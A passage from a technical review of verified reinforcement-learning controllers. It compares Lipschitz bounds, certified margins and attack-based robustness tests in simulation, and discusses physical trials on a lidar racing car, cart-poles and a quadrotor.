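Among the existing methods, the verified horizon had almost no consistent relation to observed safety. One task showed a strong negative correlation, but observed safety in that task ranged only from 99.1% to 99.6%, so the correlation rests on very small differences. With only five controllers, even a correlation of 0.9 in either direction could arise by chance.

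VSRL does better on both measures in every task. Its controllers never failed in testing, although the proofs covered only 15 to 80 of the 500 steps. The tasks themselves probably explain some of this success. With moving obstacles, every existing method had the same observed safety at 50 steps as at 500, so almost all failures happened early and a 50-step proof covered the dangerous part of the run. With fixed obstacles, the MBPPO controller was safe from 99.9% of starting states after 50 steps but from only 84.5% after 500, so most of its failures came after the steps a 50-step proof would cover.

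Verifiability clearly reduced reward in lane following, where VSRL averaged 214 and the other methods averaged between 326 and 383. In the other tasks, VSRL's reward was closer to theirs.

### Lipschitz bounds and return under perturbation

Lipschitz bounds are usually loose, but they could still rank controllers correctly if they overestimate every controller's sensitivity by a similar factor.

Meyer, Berberich and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Generalization in Quantum Reinforcement Learning via Lipschitz Regularization*, tested this idea on CartPole using a four-qubit quantum circuit in place of a neural network. Each reading, multiplied by a trained weight, sets the angle of a rotation in the circuit. The circuit's Lipschitz bound is twice the sum of the absolute values of its 24 input weights. Training maximises the return minus $\lambda$ times a penalty on the squares of these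 weights.

The researchers trained 100 controllers at each of six values of the penalty weight $\lambda$, from 0 to 0.5, then added Gaussian noise to the normalised readings. When the noise was substantial, stronger penalties generally went with higher returns. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the average return was higher than without a penalty at every noise level tested. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty outweighed the reward during training, and the controllers did much worse when there was little noise.

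Meyer and colleagues describe this as a direct correlation between smaller bounds and higher return, but they base it on a plot of averages and give no coefficient. The test also used random noise, whereas a Lipschitz bound concerns the worst-case error. Because $\lambda$ changes the whole training process, the averages don't show whether the bound predicts which of two controllers trained with the same $\lambda$ is more robust.

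*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested controllers with both random and deliberately harmful errors in their readings. The controllers learned by imitating recorded runs of an expert controller, not by reinforcement learning. A training penalty discouraged the product of the layer norms from exceeding a chosen target. On three simulated robots and CartPole, the penalty raised the lowest average return in the tests by 11% to 63% and reduced the return without noise by less than 3%. Lower targets generally reduced the loss of return under attack, but when the target was too low, the controller reacted too little to perform well even with correct readings.

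The bound is useless as a guarantee in the CartPole test. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a Lipschitz constant of 10 and an error of 0.10, it allows a loss of at least 10,000, although no controller can lose more than 100. The bound still seems to give some information about which controllers are more robust, but the researchers warn that a large Lipschitz constant does not show that a controller is fragile.

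The CartPole results also depend on the attack. The attacks were Robust Sarsa and an adversary trained to change the controller's action as much as possible. The SR²L training method penalises changes in the action near the states in the recorded runs.

| Training | No noise | Action-changing adversary | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 483 | 195 | 186 |
| Target Lipschitz constant of 10 | 473 | 301 | 207 |
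| SR²L | 440 | 235 | 177 |

Limiting the Lipschitz constant raised the return by 54% under the action-changing adversary but by only 11% under Robust Sarsa. Whether SR²L is more robust than plain imitation also depends on which adversary is used.

Pruning is a clearer case of the bound and the tests giving different results. Pedley and colleagues proved that pruning never worsens their global bound on the lost return. They also trained pruned controllers for three simulated robots and measured the return under four kinds of perturbation, averaging over five training runs.

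| Robot | Effect of pruning more weights |
|---|---|
| Hopper | Robustness rises until about 40% of weights are gone, then natural return declines |
| HalfCheetah | Natural return holds up until about 70% |
| Walker2d | Robustness rises at first, then collapses beyond 50% |

On Walker2d, a ranking by sparsity alone would therefore favour controllers whose performance had already collapsed without an attack. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound limits only the reward lost under attack, and a robot that falls immediately has almost no reward to lose.

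The theorem also applies only to fixed weights. Pedley and colleagues prune during training, and the training steps between pruning rounds can increase both the remaining weights and the bound. A more heavily pruned controller may therefore end up with a larger bound.

The gains also varied with the attack. On Hopper, moderate pruning added several hundred points of return under the action-difference attack and Robust Sarsa, but its gains were smaller and less consistent under an attack guided by the value function. At the best pruning level for each robot, robustness was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned controller. The researchers chose these levels using the same robustness scores, so the figures probably overstate the gain on new tests.

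### What a correlation study would need to control

A limited search found no study that reports a correlation between verified margins and measured robustness across many controllers. The evidence from certified returns is also inconclusive. CAMP's certificates mostly agreed with attack results about which training method was better, but CAROL's did not, and the reward-martingale bounds were trained using simulated returns.

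Meyer and colleagues trained 600 controllers for the same task, so they already had much of what such a study needs. Plotting each controller's bound against its return under attack, separately for each $\lambda$, would show whether the bound predicts anything beyond the effect of the penalty. A smaller sample could be enough, since about 30 controllers would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level.

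Even in a larger sample, the correlation could be misleading if only some of the controllers were trained to target the verifier. VSRL's training loss includes the same kind of bounds that later verify the controller. Adding VSRL to the other five methods raised the correlation for the three-dimensional drone from 0.26 to 0.59 without changing the relation among those five. Such training can also weaken a correlation by making a network easier to verify without making it harder to attack. A fair study would report the correlation separately for controllers trained with and without the verifier.

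Network size can change the bound without changing the controller's behaviour. Since $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, an extra ReLU layer can pass every signal through unchanged. The matrices that split and recombine the signals each have a norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so adding the layer doubles the product of the layer norms. Adding five of these layers makes the Lipschitz bound 32 times larger but leaves every action the same. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik face a similar problem with longer horizons, because each further step makes the combined network deeper and the verifier's bounds looser for the same amount of computation. Size may also affect true robustness, so comparing networks of equal size is safer than correcting for the difference afterwards.

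The proof and the test must also concern the same controller and the same property. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a study of steering several agents to their goals without collisions, the certificate applies only to the smoothed version of each controller, but the researchers deployed the unsmoothed one. The methods with the largest certified radius, 0.207, performed poorly even without an attack. Smoothing the deployed controllers would have cut their success rate without attacks to about 65%.

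Two tests may have no common scale even when both use CartPole. Venkatesh and colleagues allowed an error of 0.05 in raw units, which is nearly four times as large as the minimum of Krish and colleagues in pole angle, but less than a third as large in both velocities. Neither set of errors contains the other, so a controller could have the larger margin under one definition and the smaller under the other, even if both proofs are correct.

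Weak attacks can also obscure how well verified margins predict measured robustness. On InvertedPendulum, Robust Sarsa defeated the ordinary DDPG controller but not the one trained with convex relaxation. When Zhang and colleagues (2020) removed the penalty that keeps the attack's value estimates smooth, both controllers kept their full return. The two look equally robust under this weaker attack, so a certificate that correctly ranked the convex-relaxation controller higher would appear to have no predictive value. For small systems with discrete actions and short horizons, the exact search of Krish and colleagues could avoid this problem by replacing the attack.

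## Evidence from physical systems

On a real machine, the sensors have faults that both the safety proof and the simulator may leave out, the motors respond differently from the modelled ones, and the processor computes each action with limited precision. Only a few researchers have run verified or carefully modelled controllers on real machines.

### A racing car that steers by laser

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for a small racing car that drives down a hallway and around a right-angled turn at up to about 2.4 m/s. The controller only steers, using lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays. The verifier, Verisig, computes reachable sets, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of rays because a ray may hit different walls depending on where the car is. Verisig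 could handle about 40 rays, and the 12 controllers the researchers ran on the car used 21.

The property required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any start in a range 20 cm wide. Verisig split this range into narrow strips and used narrower ones when a proof failed. It proved the property for ten controllers and did not finish on the other two. The researchers then drove each controller ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times in the unmodified hallway. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the proved property.

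| Result of the proof | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified with 0.5 cm strips | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Verified only with 0.2 cm strips | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not verified | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 90% of runs and the unverified ones in 95%. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting, but the results show only that verified controllers were usually safe, not that they were safer than the unverified ones.

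In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm explains why controllers that were easier to verify seem to have done better. All six controllers trained with TD3, an improved version of DDPG, were verifiable with wide strips, and they were safe in 50 of 60 runs. Among the six trained with DDPG, the one verified with wide strips was safe in 2 of 10 runs, the three that needed narrow strips in 12 of 30, and the two unverified ones in 8 of 20.

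The model did not include reflections. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface and does not return, the lidar reports no obstacle in that direction. Over 90% of the other rays were within 5 cm of the model's prediction, but the reading from a lost ray can be wrong by metres, so a proof for small sensor errors would not have applied to it. Some rays were lost even when the shiny surfaces were covered, and they caused the crashes in those tests too.

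Ivanov and colleagues then simulated four of the controllers with five rays missing near the turn. The controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten real runs in the unmodified hallway. The simulation ranked the four correctly once it included the missing rays, but the researchers had chosen this fault after seeing the real crashes. They could not train a controller that tolerated it.

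### Cart-poles on the bench

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) tested how much the accuracy of the training model matters. They trained one balancing controller on a detailed model of their laboratory cart-pole and another on a linear model that ignores friction and some of the rotational energy. Both controllers balanced the pole in simulation, and the second did so even on the detailed model.

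On the real cart-pole, the controller from the linear model let the pole fall or ran off the track in three of five undisturbed runs. In the other two, it kept the pole up for more than 40 seconds but shook constantly. The controller from the detailed model balanced the pole in all five runs and recovered from hand taps that tilted it by up to about 14°. If the two controllers were equally good, a split as uneven as five steady runs against none would occur by chance about once in 126 times. However, Xu and Tran trained only one controller on each model, so another training run might have turned out differently.

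Xu and Tran suspect that the missing cart friction was a main cause of the failures, because the second controller's motion was more sensitive to it. This can't be the whole explanation, since that controller also worked in the detailed simulation, which included friction. Either the estimated friction was wrong, or something missing from both models contributed, such as sensor noise or delay.

They also estimated regions of attraction by simulating 80,979 starting states for 40 seconds each. A start counted as successful if the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole was nearly upright at the end.

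| Training model | Simulated on | Successful starts | Real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 33% | – |
| Linear | Detailed | 20% | 3 of 5 failed |
| Detailed | Detailed | 57% | None of 5 failed |

The two controllers ranked in the same order in the estimates on the detailed model as in the real runs. But the percentages do not measure the size of the regions, because Xu and Tran concentrated their later samples around starts that had already succeeded. Their original sampling box included cart speeds of up to 10 m/s. Given their motor and friction constants, a cart leaving the centre at much more than 4 m/s cannot stop within 0.2 metres, so well over half of that box must be unrecoverable.

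The box also extended only to a pole angle of 11.5°, the limit at which training episodes ended. The real controller therefore recovered from larger angles than it had trained on. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from anticlockwise ones, although the equations of motion are symmetric, so a single tolerance in degrees does not show this difference.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, a follow-up on the same equipment, also reports recovery from taps of up to about 14° in five runs. These are probably the same runs, so they do not count as a replication. The researchers added a second controller that swings the pole up and hands over to the balancing controller near the top. They first set the handover limits from the estimated region of attraction, but these limits were too restrictive, and wider ones worked.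 The estimate was conservative partly because any movement beyond 0.2 metres counted as a failure, although the real track extended further.

The first swing-up controller worked in simulation but broke a plastic wheel on the cart within two seconds. It had changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. Adding noise to the simulation reproduced this switching, so the researchers added a filter that smooths the voltage and trained seven more controllers. Only one of them worked on the real cart.

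Average reward in the noise-free simulation would have been a poor way to choose the controller that worked. Five of the six failed controllers had a higher average, and the highest belonged to one that never swung the pole up, even in simulation. The success rate under the strongest simulated disturbance was a better guide. The controller that worked succeeded in all 100 of those episodes, while the others succeeded in at most 88.

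### Statistical verification followed by robot trials

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, verify controllers during training and then test them on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor. They train with an evolution strategy, which changes the network's weights at random and moves them in the directions that improve performance over whole episodes. After each stage, they use statistical model checking to test the controller on random starts and random noise. If they find no violation, they enlarge the region of starting states and train again. The final guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of the scenarios drawn from the final region violate the safety limits or fall short of a stated return.

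The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified region of a linear controller on the cart-pole, and 224 times as large on the quadrotor. These ratios compare volumes in four and twelve dimensions, respectively. Both correspond to an average increase in width of about 57% per dimension, so the quadrotor's larger ratio reflects its greater number of dimensions. The guarantees also differ. The linear controller's guarantee covers every starting state in its region, but only for a simplified linear model.

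In tests on the real cart-pole, the cart started up to 0.28 metres from the centre, with and without a strong fan blowing. The linear controller and two evolved controllers kept the pole up for 20 seconds. The evolved controller that had trained with sensor and motor noise settled within 1.7 seconds in every test, while the linear controller needed over 18 seconds in five of the six. In the sixth, the linear controller settled in 2.4 seconds with the fan on, compared with 19 seconds from the same start with the fan off. The fan should not normally help, so results probably vary a lot from run to run.

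On the real quadrotor, the linear controller failed when the fan was on, but both evolved controllers finished the course. The guarantee did not cover the fan, because verification modeled only random errors of about 5% in each sensor reading and 1% in each motor command. The sensor errors also shrink to zero as the reading does, so verification included almost no sensor noise near the upright position, where a cart-pole controller spends most of its time.

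These trials can't show whether passing the statistical check predicts success, because Curcio and colleagues tested only verified controllers on the machines. The four ordinary reinforcement-learning controllers had failed the check in simulation and were never run on the machines.

Curcio and colleagues argue that a larger verified region indicates that a controller is ready for real use. They compared controllers from the first and last stages of training, each verified for its own region. On the cart-pole, the first-stage controller trained without noise failed to stabilise the system, and the one trained with noise was less steady than its final version. In a detailed quadrotor simulator, neither first-stage controller finished the course. But the final controllers had also trained for longer and on harder starting states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of region size.

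Two months later, largely the same group published evidence against using the region in this way. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks with the same method. Some computed the whole action, while others only added a correction to a linear controller. The researchers also trained both types by reinforcement learning and tested the best verified controller of each kind on the real machines.

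| Controller | Cart-pole, 50 decisions per second | Cart-pole, 100 per second | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved network | Stable | Stable | Finished the course |
| Evolved correction | Slight oscillation | Sustained oscillation | Crashed at both rates |
| Reinforcement learning | None verified | Severe instability | None verified |
| Reinforcement-learning correction | Persistent oscillation | Stronger oscillation | None verified |

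On the quadrotor at 50 decisions per second, the correction controllers had larger verified regions than the networks that computed the whole action, reaching on average 94% of the possible enlargement compared with 82%. They also performed better in the detailed simulator but crashed on the real quadrotor. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the underlying linear controller, whose approximate model did not match the real quadrotor. Verification in a simulator that shares this mismatch cannot detect the problem.

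The cart-pole oscillations do not necessarily contradict the guarantees, because the safety limits allowed the pole to lean by up to 46°. The reinforcement-learning controllers were also verified only for the smaller initial region, which may not include the 0.28-metre start used in the bench test.

### The difference between real numbers and computer arithmetic

Rounding can make a controller's code behave differently from the exact arithmetic in a proof, even if the model of the machine is perfect. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives a safety proof that holds for unlimited time and accounts for rounding and for errors in sensing and actuation.

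One example of the problem is a robot at distance $p$ from a wall that chooses a speed $v$ towards it once every $T$ seconds. If the robot can only move forwards, any speed with $Tv \le p$ is safe in exact arithmetic. But when the robot is touching the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and the slightest error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because repeated small errors can still push the robot up to the wall. The rule therefore has a safety margin of zero, so no controller that follows it can be proved safe under speed errors.

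Allowing the robot to reverse fixes this. If the controller chooses the speed $f(p)$, the proof has to show that

$$p - T\,[f(p+d)+e] \ge 0$$

for every $p \ge 0$, every sensor error $d$ and every speed error $e$ within their limits. The speed error covers both rounding and an inaccurate motor. In the example, $T = 1$ and $f(p) = 9.5 - 100/(p+10)$, so a robot touching the wall backs away at speed 0.5. Teuber and colleagues prove safety for errors of up to 0.25 in both quantities. In the worst case, the robot at the wall still backs away at 0.006. Solving the inequality exactly gives a true margin of about 0.253 for equal errors, so the verified margin is 99% of the true one.

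A separate program then searches for the arithmetic that needs the least computation while staying within the proved error limit. A 32-bit version of the controller had a rounding error of at most 0.000005 and took 68 processor cycles. A version with at most 17 bits took 30 cycles and still met the limit of 0.25. Any rounding error uses up part of this limit, leaving less for errors in the motor.

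The same problem appeared in a published safety rule for cruise control, which relied on the car braking with exactly full force at the last possible moment. After changing the rule, Teuber and colleagues proved a network with 256 ReLU units safe for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. The proof took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when no errors were allowed. For a version that can only brake, coast or accelerate, rounding can always flip some decisions, as on CartPole, so the proof must show that the car stays safe wherever a flip is possible.

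Teuber and colleagues compiled the code for a programmable chip but did not test it on a vehicle. Their method also limits only the errors included in the model, so it would not have covered the racing car's lost rays unless the researchers had modelled them. A guarantee for a network does not carry over to a compressed version, so Cao and colleagues train small networks from the start instead of shrinking them after verification.

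### How much a few runs can establish

Very few physical trials involve verified controllers. Besides the racing car and the work by Curcio, Cao and their colleagues, *ROVER* (2025) reports runs of a small wheeled robot with its controller before and after retraining guided by verification. Both controllers reached the goal, and the retrained one took a smoother path, although it turned more often than in simulation. None of these studies measured the smallest sensor error that makes the real machine fail and compared it with a verified margin for the same error.

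The samples are also small. Five runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 45%, and ten lower that limit to 26%. Confirming a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, which is less than two hours of 20-second cart-pole tests, excluding resets. Ranking controllers would take far more runs, about 435 of each for an 80% chance of distinguishing a controller that is safe in 90% of runs from one that is safe in 95%.

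A single crash of a verified controller is enough to show that one of the assumptions behind its verification was wrong. In the racing car's case, the researchers could identify the assumption from the lidar records.

Shared equipment would make larger samples easier to collect. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025) notes that few projects offer a standard real robot for repeating experiments. It describes a competition in which teams ran their controllers on the same kind of double pendulum while someone disturbed it with a stick. The hardware design and software are open source, so other laboratories could build the same machine and add their runs to a common record.
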